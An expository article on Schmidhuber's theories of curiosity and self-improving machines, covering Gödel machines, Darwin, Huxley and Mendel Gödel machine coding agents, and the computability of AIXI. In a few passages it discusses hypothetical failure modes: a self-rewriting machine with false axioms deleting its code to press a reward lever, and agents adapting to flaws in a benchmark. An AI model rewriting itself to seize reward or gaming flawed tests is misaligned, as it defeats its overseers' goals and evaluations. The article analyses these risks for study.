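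Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward the agent for improving its predictions. His 1991 system had four networks: a model of the world, a network that estimated the model's prediction error, a network that rated actions, and one that chose them. The reward was the change in the estimated error, so an observation that lowered the estimate for a situation from 0.4 to 0.3 earned the agent 0.1. For random events, the estimate settles around a fixed level, and its small rises and falls cancel out. He also described a variant with a network that predicts how much each observation will change the world model's output. Noise pushes the output up about as often as down, so this network learns to predict no net change from it.

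Reiner Wahnsiedler tested the system in an artificial two-dimensional world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others followed fixed rules. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the curious agent had learned which states could still improve the model and spent less time on the rest. However, random exploration is a weak baseline, and a world with 100 states is very small.

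Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, defined the reward statistically. Their agent counted how often each action in each state led to each next state, and used the frequencies as estimates of the probabilities. Its reward was the amount by which a new observation changed these estimates, a form of information gain. After 5 heads in 10 tosses of a coin, another head moves the estimated probability of heads from 0.5 to about 0.545. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, another head moves it only to about 0.5005. The next toss is just as unpredictable, but the reward is about 90 times smaller. The agent therefore seeks out a random process while it can still learn the probabilities, and stops once it knows them.

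Relative entropy, one of their measures of change, is the average number of extra bits per observation that a code based on the old forecast would use if the new forecast were correct. When the forecast for heads moves from 0.5 to 0.9, for example, it is about 0.53 bits. This is close to compression progress, but relative entropy is never negative, so a learner is rewarded both when its forecast moves away from the truth and when it moves back. On fixed data, compression progress would be negative for the first move and positive by the same amount for the second.

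In the larger of their two test worlds, the agent had 100 states and 100 actions. Ninety-nine states were completely predictable, and in the remaining one every action led to a random state, so nearly everything worth learning was in that state. To learn almost all of it, the curious agent needed 26 million steps and random exploration needed 1.6 billion, about 60 times as many. Early on the advantage was only about threefold, because the agent first had to find out where it could learn. In a smaller world with ten states, random exploration was ahead for about the first 8,000 steps. The researchers chose worlds in which directed exploration should help most. They report that curiosity sped up the pursuit of external reward in one environment and slowed it down in another.

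A table of frequencies cannot reveal the program behind the digits of pi, so in 1997 Schmidhuber replaced the tables with two competing modules, which he called the left brain and the right brain. Both could write programs in a universal programming language. A program could make the agent act, process the observations that followed, and output 0 or 1. If one module bet on 0 and the other accepted the bet and chose 1, the system ran the program and transferred the loser's stake to the winner as intrinsic reward.

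Either module could refuse a bet, and neither had a reason to bet on noise, because it couldn't expect to win. Once both had learned a regularity, they made the same prediction and had nothing to bet on. They could profit only when they disagreed, and the loser could learn from each defeat. The scheme also let the agent ignore detail. It could bet on whether a car would appear without predicting every pixel of the image, or on a mathematical result that involved no observation. Running programs took time that the modules could have used to win other bets, so they had an incentive to prefer experiments that were quick as well as informative.

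Schmidhuber reports that these agents went through several stages of behaviour, with later skills building on earlier ones. He also reports that in experiments with the 1991, 1995 and 1997 designs, intrinsic reward made the agents collect external reward faster. These systems only approximate the general theory, which he worked out from 2006 onwards. To keep the computation at each step constant, none of them tested its predictor on the whole history. An agent that checks only recent data can forget what it learned earlier without losing any reward. The experiments therefore support rewarding learning progress in general, but not the full formula.

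### Beauty, science, art and jokes

Schmidhuber applies the same quantities to human taste. For a given observer, the beauty of some data D at time t is

B(D, t) = −(number of bits the observer needs to encode D),

and its interestingness is the rate at which beauty increases, ∂B/∂t. In the example of the repeated pattern, beauty rises from −1,000 to −200 as the observer learns the rule. The data are interesting during the rise and boring afterwards, although they are now more beautiful than before.

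His example of beauty is the human face. An observer who has seen many faces can store a prototype and encode each new face by its deviations from it. A face that is close to the prototype, or has symmetries or simple proportions, takes few bits to encode. Schmidhuber suggests that this is why many people prefer faces that resemble their own, which they see in the mirror every day. He excludes pleasures that come from external reward. A hot bath on a cold day or a song that recalls a first kiss may feel beautiful, but neither feeling has to involve learning.

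In science, an unusually large saving of bits is a discovery. Newton's law shortened the description of many falling objects, and Einstein's general relativity saved more bits by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions. Physicists have no general method for finding the shortest program that fits their data, so they study a small part of the world at a time and look for a description shorter than the best one known. Schmidhuber thinks artists do much the same when they combine familiar things in a way that reveals an unnoticed connection. A scientist has to state the new regularity formally, though, while someone looking at a painting may enjoy the progress without being able to say what has become simpler.

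In Schmidhuber's account, the best song to hear next depends on the listener. A song that someone has just heard ten times in a row has become too predictable, and one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality seems arbitrary. The best song has some unexpected harmonies that the listener can quickly learn to recognize. Schmidhuber thinks Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because its structure is harder to hear, and that listeners who have studied its principles tend to like it more. Earlier theorists had looked for one ideal proportion of the unexpected in a work of art, which Max Bense put at about 37%. Schmidhuber needs no such figure, because the same work can yield a large improvement in compression for one listener and none for another.

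Schmidhuber applies the same analysis to the joke that biological organisms are driven by the "Four Big F's": feeding, fighting, fleeing, mating. A reader who expects another word beginning with F predicts the last item badly, so at first it takes extra bits to encode. The reader then sees how it fits the list and which word it replaces, and can encode the text in fewer bits. If the last item took 20 bits at first and 8 afterwards, the fun would equal the 12 bits saved. A random last word would be just as unexpected, but nobody would laugh, because the reader could never save those bits.

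### Evidence from people

The human evidence Schmidhuber cites is about visual attention. In 2005 Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi found that a measure they called Bayesian surprise explained certain patterns of human visual attention better than some earlier measures. Bayesian surprise is how much an observation changes an observer's beliefs, and Schmidhuber points out that it is formally identical to the information gain he and his co-authors had used ten years earlier. The result supports information gain as a partial account of attention. It doesn't show that learning is what makes art or jokes enjoyable, since people also look at things that frighten or puzzle them.

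Schmidhuber offers illustrations, but no measurements, for his account of beauty, art and humour. He learned to juggle three balls after the age of 25, and noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he made progress. His small daughter grinned the same way when she first managed to stand. He also constructed drawings from simple geometric rules, including a woman's face and a butterfly beside a vase, and says that people who understand the rules of the butterfly drawing tend to appreciate it more. Nobody knows what compressor a person uses, so it is easy to say afterwards that a popular song must have offered compression progress and that an unpopular one was too simple or too complex.

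The 2009 revision of *Driven by Compression Progress* proposes a better test, which Schmidhuber had not yet carried out. Volunteers would try to predict sequences of events with hidden patterns of varying difficulty, and rate how rewarding they found the task as their predictions improved. If people liked surprise, the ratings should be highest at the start, when they predict worst. If they liked simplicity, the ratings should be highest at the end. Schmidhuber's theory implies a peak in between, when predictions are improving fastest, and no reward once they stop improving.

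## The Gödel machine: changing one's own code after a proof or a test

### What counts as self-improvement

The curious agent in Schmidhuber's compression theory gets better at compressing, but the procedure that trains its compressor stays as the designer wrote it. His theory of self-improvement is about changing that procedure. It goes back to his 1987 diploma thesis, where he used genetic programming, a method that breeds programs by mutation and selection, to breed better versions of genetic programming itself.

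In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) sets two conditions for true recursive self-improvement. The designer must write the initial learning algorithm in a universal programming language, with instructions that can change the algorithm's own code in any computable way. A framework around this code must also ensure that only useful changes survive. These conditions exclude a neural network that learns new images faster because it has already learned others, and a program that only adjusts a few settings of its learning method.

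Schmidhuber's main designs for self-improvement differ in how they establish that a change is useful. The success-story algorithm measures reward after the change, while the Gödel machine requires a proof beforehand. Neither criterion involves curiosity or compression. Schmidhuber lists curiosity as a separate line of work that he has combined with self-improvement.

### The success-story algorithm

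An agent that changes its own way of learning can't easily find out whether the change helped. The benefit may come much later, through further changes that the first one made possible. The agent has only one life in which to observe it, and learning uses up part of that life. Schmidhuber proposed a method for this situation in 1994, and *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes it in full.

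Before each change, the agent saves the parts of its policy that it is about to overwrite. At certain checkpoints, which the policy itself can schedule, the algorithm calculates the average reward per step since each earlier checkpoint whose changes are still in force. These averages must rise from the oldest checkpoint to the newest:

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

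Here R(t) is the total reward up to the present time t, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the earlier checkpoints. If the average since the latest checkpoint is no higher than the preceding average, the algorithm restores the policy from before that checkpoint and compares again.

Suppose an agent earns 10 points in its first 100 steps, changes its policy, and earns 20 in the next 100. It has averaged 0.2 points per step since the change and 0.15 over its whole life, so it keeps the change. It then makes another change and earns only 15 points in the next 100 steps. The average since step 200 is 0.15, which is below the average of 0.175 since step 100, so the algorithm undoes the later change. The earlier one survives because 0.175 is still above the lifetime average of 0.15. The average for each change includes everything the agent has earned since making it, so a change that leads to later improvements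 gets credit for them.

In one implementation by Schmidhuber and colleagues, the agent looks for solutions by Levin search. When a program solves a problem, the agent raises the probability of that program's instructions, so that later searches try similar programs sooner. For example, there might be ten instructions, each with probability 0.1 at every position, and the agent moves each successful instruction's probability halfway to 1, which halves the probabilities of the others at that position. A three-instruction program that has just worked then rises in probability from 0.001 to about 0.17. But a program that differs from it at every position falls to 0.000125, so the search takes about eight times as long to reach it. The change may help or hurt on later problems, so the agent needs a way to undo it. Schmidhuber and colleagues report large savings in search time on sequences of increasingly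 complex tasks in which the agent could observe only part of its surroundings.

The algorithm assumes that a change that has increased reward so far will continue to do so. Its only evidence is a single observation, the reward since the change, so it may keep a harmful change because the environment happened to become easier at the same time. Schmidhuber and his co-authors don't claim that the agent will find the best policy or improve at any particular speed. An agent that never changes itself also satisfies the criterion.

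### How the Gödel machine works

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a machine that must prove a change to its code is worthwhile before making it, instead of measuring the results afterward. He named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can contain statements about itself. The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. A problem solver deals with the environment and can be any existing method, including Hutter's computable agent AIXItl. A proof searcher looks for new code to replace the old, including its own.

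The proofs start from axioms that the designer supplies. They describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the initial code, including the proof searcher
- whatever the designer knows or assumes about the environment, for example that some computable probability distribution produces the observations
- the rewards for particular inputs and the costs of computing and acting
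- the utility function, usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life
- ordinary arithmetic, logic and probability theory.

The code can contain a complete description of itself without being circular, since a program can print its own text. The proof searcher builds a proof line by line. It can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or record the current contents of part of the memory as a fact. These operations can't introduce an invalid step. The proofs to try come from a form of Levin search over programs that write proofs, because a short program can often write a long proof.

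The search ends when the machine has proved what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(switch to the new code at time t₁) > u(keep running the old code at time t₁),

where u is the utility function. The theorem refers to a particular moment because the machine goes on changing while it searches. If that moment hasn't yet passed, the machine waits for it and then hands control to the new code.

The utility of a rewrite depends partly on how long the rewrite takes. Suppose the current problem solver earns 1 point every 10 steps, and a rewrite would double this rate but take 10,000 steps, during which it earns nothing. With a million steps left, rewriting yields 198,000 points, compared with 100,000 for not rewriting. With 15,000 steps left, rewriting yields only 1,000 points, compared with 1,500. The machine doesn't have to calculate these totals exactly, because it only has to prove which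 is larger. In Schmidhuber's example, an agent with an empty fridge realizes at 8 pm that the shops close at 8.30. It can prove that it should set off now without first working out the best route.

### The optimality theorem

Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, in the sense that starting it now has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative. The machine therefore won't accept a small improvement when waiting for a better one would have higher utility. This is because the old code includes the search, so the value of keeping that code includes the value of everything the search would find later.

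For example, a candidate rewrite might be worth 120 points, and the present problem solver 100 if it never changed. If further search is likely to find a rewrite worth 200, keeping the old code might be worth 160 on average. The target theorem for the candidate is then false, so the machine can't prove it from true axioms. The value of the new code also depends on how it will later rewrite itself, so a proof that switching is better has to cover those rewrites too. The machine can change its utility function, but only if the change is an improvement according to the old one.

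The guarantee depends on the axioms. Schmidhuber assumes they are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If they wrongly imply that pressing a certain lever will produce reward forever, the machine may prove that it should delete all its code except the part that presses the lever.

The word "globally" is also weaker than it sounds. The theorem compares a rewrite only with what this particular machine would otherwise do, not with programs it would never find. If the proof searcher would need a thousand years to reach an excellent rewrite, the machine can adopt a mediocre one and still satisfy the theorem. The theorem holds even for a machine that never finds a proof and so never changes.

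### Useful changes that nobody can prove useful

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Some rewrites may therefore be useful even though the machine can never prove that they are. Schmidhuber accepts this limit but doesn't think it should worry anyone, because if no proof exists, "then humans cannot do much either". He adds that many classic impossibility results concern infinitely many cases, while a real machine faces a limited number of events in a limited life.

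Proofs that do exist may take too long to find. If there are ten possible instructions, a proof-writing program of 20 instructions has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and the search runs for roughly 10²⁰ steps for every step that this program needs. At ten trillion steps a second, each of the program's steps would take almost four months. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can speed up its own proof searcher, which AIXItl can't do. But it must find the proof for the first speed-up at the original speed. He leaves open which helpful theorems a designer should add to the axioms so that the machine needn't prove them.

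His comparison with humans is the weakest part of the defence, because people often improve things without a proof, by trying a change and keeping it if it works. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a program that uses a language model to write code. The tool sounds useful but may hinder the model, depending on its training, and no one can prove whether it will help.

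A Gödel machine could in principle learn from trials too. It might prove that running an experiment and acting on the result raises its expected reward. That proof would need axioms about how test results bear on future performance. A faster theorem prover wouldn't supply these axioms, and it is hard to see where a designer would get them for a large language model.

### Löb's theorem and successors

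Another difficulty arises when a rewrite leaves a proof searcher in place. The new code will rewrite itself again whenever it finds a suitable proof, so the old code has to prove in advance that those later rewrites will be good. The natural argument for this is that the new code acts only on what it has proved, which helps only if what it proves is true. If both versions use the same axioms, the old code would therefore have to prove that its own axioms are reliable, which a theorem of the logician Martin Löb rules out.

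By Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove the claim "if P is provable, then P is true", they also prove P. The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P is true". Suppose L is provable. The axioms then also prove that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of P. Since P is provable, the original claim implies that P is true. So if L is provable, then P is true, which is equivalent to L. This argument therefore proves L, and since L is now provable, P follows.

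A system that could prove the claim for every P would prove everything, including 0 = 1. *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* applies the theorem to an agent that tries to prove, before running a successor, that any action the successor recommends is safe. If the agent could infer that an action is safe from the existence of a proof that it is safe, it could prove that any action is safe, even a harmful one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013, and it became known as the Löbian obstacle. An agent may be able to prove that a successor with weaker axioms is reliable, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

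Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, considered an extra axiom that lets an agent rely on future versions of itself that use the same proof system. The axiom was too strong and could justify terrible decisions. For example, an agent that has to press a button some day can put it off, because it can prove that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed. Tomorrow's version can reason the same way, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares also found that, under certain assumptions about the outside world, their agent could justify changes that left most of its design intact.

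Schmidhuber's optimality theorem doesn't remove the obstacle, because it applies only after the machine has proved a target theorem, and Löb's theorem limits which target theorems the machine can prove. Schmidhuber expects a machine could easily prove the value of doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if those rewrites are good, and showing that seems to require an assurance about later proofs that Löb's theorem rules out. A rewrite that deletes the proof searcher and just keeps pressing a lever avoids the problem because it involves no later proofs.

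The most promising reply is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would tile, meaning preserve their properties from one version to the next, but the paper sketches some basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. Schmidhuber thinks a probabilistic Gödel machine may be the most realistic kind, because all physical hardware makes errors. Even so, small risks can add up over many generations. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of doing serious harm, the chance that at least one of a thousand rewrites does so is about 63%.

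### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Working systems of this kind replace the proof with a test. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the program that changes itself is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the Python code around it. This code contains the model's instructions, provides its tools and sets the order of its steps. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

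Zhang and colleagues store every working agent in an archive. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent examines the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks. It discards the agent if it no longer runs or can no longer edit code, but otherwise keeps it, even if it scores worse than its parent. The success-story algorithm would undo such a change. Zhang and colleagues keep the weaker agents because they sometimes lead to better ones, and the line of descent to their best agent included two drops in score.

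The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a collection of exercises in several programming languages. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on samples of SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot collection. Among other things, the agents had learned to edit individual lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

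In a control run, the original agent wrote all the modifications, and progress soon tapered off. This is the best evidence that the improvement was recursive, because it suggests that the later agents were better at modifying code as well as at solving tasks. The gains also carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the main run, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5%.

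The language model never changed, and neither did the rules for running the archive and choosing parents. Schmidhuber's definition allows a fixed framework around the self-modifying code, so the fixed rules alone wouldn't disqualify the system. The frozen model is a greater restriction, because it limits what every agent can do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training code, but a single run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks without retraining.

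### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine treats a high score on programming tasks as a sign that an agent will also be good at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026, first released in 2025). On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine's estimate of an agent's promise correlated at only 0.29 with the best score among the agent's descendants.

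Their own system therefore scores an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants, dividing the total number of tests they have passed by the total they have taken. Suppose agent A has passed 12 of 20 tests and its descendants 10 of 40, while agent B has passed 8 of 20 and its descendants 28 of 40. A's own score is higher, but the clade scores are 37% for A and 60% for B, so the system will usually choose B as the next parent. On the same 60 tasks, an estimate of this kind had a correlation of 0.78 with the descendants' best score. These correlations give more weight to agents with more tests. When every agent counts equally, they are 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.51 for the clade estimate, a much smaller difference.

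Wang and colleagues prove a theorem linking this measure to the original Gödel machine. If the system knew the true expected value of the best agent that each clade would produce, it could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score counts, that tests are repeatable, that proofs take no time and that every self-modification uses the same amount of resources. These assumptions remove much of what made Schmidhuber's problem hard, since his machine has a single life and every step of its search uses up some of that life. The real system also can only estimate each clade's value.

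On the 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 40.0% to 56.7%, and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% from the same start. The two-task gap is too small to show which method is better, though the Huxley version used less than half the processor time. On Polyglot, the Huxley version improved from 20.3% to 30.5%, compared with 27.1% for the Darwin version. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, its score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. As before, agents could change their instructions, tools and control logic, but not the model's weights or the search method.

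SWE-bench Verified has since lost its value as a test. In February 2026, OpenAI said that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). These flaws affect agents' absolute scores more than the difference between two agents that use the same model, but an agent can still adapt to the quirks of a flawed test. Wang and colleagues also tried their best agent on tasks from SWE-bench Lite that were not used in the search. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its first ancestor and 39.6% for a leading agent designed by people. So the self-modifications helped on new tasks, but the agent beat the human design by about one task out of 207.

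### Systems from 2026

Both of these systems base each modification on a single failed attempt at a task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent compare attempts. It can compare its own attempts at different tasks, to tell a recurring weakness from a one-off failure, or compare its attempt with how an agent from another branch of the archive handled the same task. It then writes its own modification instead of copying the other agent's code.

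With the same model and 200 test runs each, the Mendel version improved from 68.3% to 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, and the Huxley version reached 73.3%. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the Mendel version improved from 50.8% to 93.2%, and the Huxley version reached 77.9%. On a sample of SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection, the Mendel agent developed on Polyglot scored 26.7%, compared with 16.7% for the initial agent and 13.3% for the Huxley agent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

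The language model again stayed fixed. With a newer model, the first agent, before any modification, solved 68.3% of its SWE-bench tasks, more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved after 80 rounds. The two papers may have used different samples of tasks, but much of the progress between them probably came from newer language models, which the agents did not help make.

Other systems let the agent change more of the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) puts Gödel Agent (2025) and Hyperagents (2026) in this group. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Gödel Agent replaces parts of its own program while it runs. This is closer to Schmidhuber's idea of code that can change how it learns, but without his requirement that a proof come first.

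## How AIXI's incomputability is handled

All these coding agents run on ordinary computers, but AIXI can't. To choose an action, AIXI needs the total weight of the programs that reproduce its history. As with Kolmogorov complexity, a computer can approximate this by running all programs in parallel. The estimate rises toward the true value as each program found to fit adds its weight. Since some programs never halt and no procedure can identify them all, the computer can't calculate how much weight is missing.

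Suppose that after a billion steps, the programs that predict a 1 next have a total weight of 0.003 and those that predict a 0 have 0.001, so the forecast for a 1 is 75%. If an 8-bit program that predicts a 0 is found to fit the history after two billion steps, it adds about 0.004 to the total for 0, and the forecast for a 1 drops to 38%.

No cleverer method can compute the Solomonoff prior, as Leike and Hutter (2017) prove in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. Suppose a program could compute it. Another program could then use it to print a sequence in which every bit is the one the prior makes less likely, so the prior would give the first t bits a probability of at most 2^−t. But the program that prints the sequence has a fixed length, say 1,000 bits, and it alone contributes 2^−1000 to that probability, however large t is. After 1,001 bits, the probability would have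 to be both at most 2^−1001 and at least 2^−1000, which is impossible. The same method can be used against any computable predictor to compute a sequence on which the predictor is wrong every time.

Dropping the programs that eventually stop printing doesn't help, although they seem to cause the trouble. To include a program in the reduced mixture, a computer would have to confirm that the program prints forever. Leike and Hutter show that, for at least one universal machine, the reduced prior is harder to compute than the original.

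### What an approximation can achieve

AIXI is incomputable on every universal machine. To prove this, Leike and Hutter suppose that some program computes AIXI's policy. A computable environment could then simulate that policy, giving no reward while the agent follows it and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first departs from it. AIXI always follows its own policy, so it receives no reward. As its predictions become accurate over its actual history, its expected reward falls towards zero. But this environment has had a positive weight from the start, so the expected reward for departing never falls below a fixed positive value. Departing would eventually have the higher expected reward, so AIXI would depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

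Solomonoff's forecasts, like Kolmogorov complexity, are at least limit computable. An agent faces a further difficulty when actions tie. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0.5. The computer's estimates might be 0.41 and 0.43 at one stage, 0.46 and 0.45 at the next, and 0.48 and 0.49 after that. Both estimates converge to 0.5, and either action would do, but the computer can keep switching between them forever because it can't establish that their values are equal.

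A small tolerance solves this. For example, an agent could keep its current action until another looks better by more than 0.05, so it stops switching once its estimates have nearly converged. Leike and Hutter call a policy ε-optimal if its expected reward is always within ε of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that an ε-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable for every ε above zero. The tolerance can also shrink towards zero over time.

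Leike and Hutter state in their abstract that AIXI itself is not limit computable, but they prove this only for Hutter's original definition of value over an endless future, on a specially chosen universal machine. That definition counts only the rewards in futures that never end. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment stops, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward, the original definition assigns the second action the higher value. Leike and Hutter recommend a corrected definition that counts every reward received. Under that definition, they prove that AIXI is incomputable and at most one level above limit computability, which leaves open whether it is limit computable on some machines.

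Ties are a minor obstacle to approximating AIXI, since ignoring them lowers the policy's value by at most ε. A more serious obstacle is that nothing shows when to stop computing. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine on which no program can compute a policy whose value is within 1/9 of AIXI's. So an engineer can't count on working out how long a computer must run to get within a given distance of the ideal. More computation brings the guesses closer in the long run, but they may get worse along the way, as in the example of the late 8-bit program.

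Leike and Hutter argued in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that an ideal agent must at least be limit computable, or it "would be useless to guide practical research". The ε-optimal versions meet this requirement, but it is weak, because an algorithm that needs longer than the age of the universe to improve its first guess would also meet it.

### AIXItl

Hutter calls incomputability the major drawback of AIXI, and he designed AIXItl to overcome it. AIXItl searches through policies, so it can use any planning method that a short program can contain. Hutter could instead have restricted AIXI's mixture to environments with short, fast programs and kept its planning method. But the resulting agent would be guaranteed to match only agents that also plan by searching every possible future, and a chess player that does this in a reasonable time is very weak.

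In every cycle, each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the expected reward from then on. AIXItl takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. A program could otherwise be selected just by printing a huge number, so AIXItl admits only programs that come with a proof that, for every possible history, the estimate is no higher than the policy's true expected reward in AIXI's mixture.

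The true value is incomputable, but a program can still be proved never to overestimate it, because the value can be approached from below. For example, a program can add up the weighted rewards it has found so far, stop after a million steps and report the total. Further computation could only raise this total, so it is never too high. With enough steps, it gets arbitrarily close to the true value.

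The designer sets a maximum program length l, a maximum number of steps t per cycle, and a maximum proof length. AIXItl then works as follows:

1. It generates every string up to the maximum proof length and keeps those that are valid proofs that some program never overrates itself.
2. It discards any of these programs that are longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for at most t steps. A program that hasn't answered by then gets an estimate of zero for that cycle.
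4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate, receives the next observation and reward, and returns to step 3.

There are about 2^l programs of length at most l, and each can use t steps, so a cycle takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. For l = 100, the factor 2^l is about 1.27 × 10^30. Even if every program needed only one step, a computer running 10^18 steps a second would take about 40,000 years to choose one action. A 100-bit program is only about as long as a twelve-letter word. Checking the proofs beforehand takes even longer, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. With proofs of 1,000 bits, there are about 10^301 strings to check.

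Hutter describes AIXItl as "effectively more intelligent" than any other agent with the same limits on time and length. In every cycle, AIXItl's chosen estimate is at least as high as that of any program within the limits for which a short enough proof exists. This comparison is of estimates, so it doesn't guarantee that AIXItl will earn more reward. Suppose program A's policy is worth 90 but A can justify an estimate of only 10, while program B's policy is worth 50 and B can justify 40. AIXItl follows B, even though A's policy is better. Hutter doubts that a sophisticated program could find good actions without being able to give some justification for them, but he grants that the justification might not translate into a provable estimate in a reasonable time.

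The limits also apply only to AIXItl's competitors. Each competitor gets t steps per cycle, while AIXItl uses about 2^l times as many. The theorem doesn't cover agents with as much computing time as AIXItl, and such an agent could be far better. Another, practical problem is that AIXItl can change programs from one cycle to the next, so a program may have to take over a plan that another began.

The result is still surprisingly general within these limits. If a program of length l could match human intelligence in t steps per cycle and prove good estimates of its own value, AIXItl would match those estimates even if no one knew what the program was. AIXItl's own code would be short because it needs little more than the search procedure and the three limits. However, it can't find the good program without also running all the bad ones.

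### The Speed Prior

*The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) proposed a different prior instead of a bounded search. Solomonoff's prior ignores running time, so a 50-bit program that prints the data in a thousand steps has the same weight as one of the same length that needs a trillion. The Speed Prior gives the slow program a billionth of the weight of the fast one. Its defining assumption is that the total probability of everything that takes more than t steps to compute is at most proportional to 1/t.

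Schmidhuber describes a coin-flipping procedure that produces this prior. As with Solomonoff, coin flips supply the bits of a program, but they also determine how long it runs. Whenever the program uses up its allotted time, the computer flips a coin. Heads doubles the limit and tails ends the run, so the chance of reaching a limit of t steps falls in proportion to 1/t. Reading a new bit of the program halves the limit, which makes an extra head necessary. Each bit therefore costs two flips, and a program of n bits that takes t steps has a weight of roughly

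2^−2n / t.

This removes the obstacle that makes Solomonoff's prior incomputable. A program that hasn't finished after a billion steps may still finish later, but all such programs together can add only about a billionth to the total. A computer can therefore stop, without determining which of the remaining programs will halt, once their combined weight is too small to change the forecast by more than a chosen margin.

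Schmidhuber's prior requires a stronger assumption about the world than Solomonoff's. Solomonoff assumes only that some program can compute the probabilities of the data, so the data may be random. Schmidhuber assumes that a machine with limited resources computes the data deterministically. He argues for this in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* by imagining a "Great Programmer" who simulates all possible universes. However powerful the programmer's computer, a universe that takes longer to compute is less likely to get computed, so an observer inside one of the simulations should expect to be in a universe that is quick to compute. On this view, the apparent randomness in quantum physics is the output of a short, fast program that nobody has found. Schmidhuber maintains that no physical evidence rules this out. But lack of contrary evidence is a weak reason to build the assumption into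 a predictor. His prior also penalizes long programs more strongly than Solomonoff's does, which matters if the data contain real noise.

Schmidhuber showed that his method predicts well when the data come from a source that resembles the Speed Prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, were the first to prove results about its accuracy on other sources. They also introduced a variant that gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^−n / t, so each bit takes half as many flips as in Schmidhuber's version.

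Their main result concerns sources whose probabilities an algorithm can estimate in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. Let L be the number of mistakes that a forecaster who knows the source would expect to make in the first n predictions. The variant's expected number of extra mistakes is at most

2D + 2√(L · D),

where D grows in proportion to the logarithm of n. If D were 20 and the informed forecaster made 10,000 mistakes, the variant would make at most about 934 more. On a sequence without randomness, L is zero and only the term 2D remains. The number of mistakes then keeps growing, but so slowly that going from a thousand predictions to a million only about doubles the bound. Solomonoff's predictor makes a finite number of mistakes on such a sequence, however long it runs, so the variant loses little accuracy in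 return for being computable.

Filan and colleagues prove that the bound on mistakes grows just as slowly for Schmidhuber's original prior on sequences without randomness, but not on noisy data. A program that reproduces a thousand coin flips has to contain about a thousand bits of noise, and the original prior counts each of those bits twice. The proof then gives a bound that grows as fast as the number of predictions, so it is useless. Filan and colleagues suspect that the original prior does predict worse on noisy data, but they haven't proved it.

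Neither prior is practical to compute. The original's computation time grows exponentially with the length of the history. For a history of 100 bits, the main factor in the bound is 2^200, or about 10^60 steps. The variant is more accurate but takes longer, with a doubly exponential bound. If a fast program without randomness generated the data, the original takes only polynomial time, but the variant may still take exponential time.

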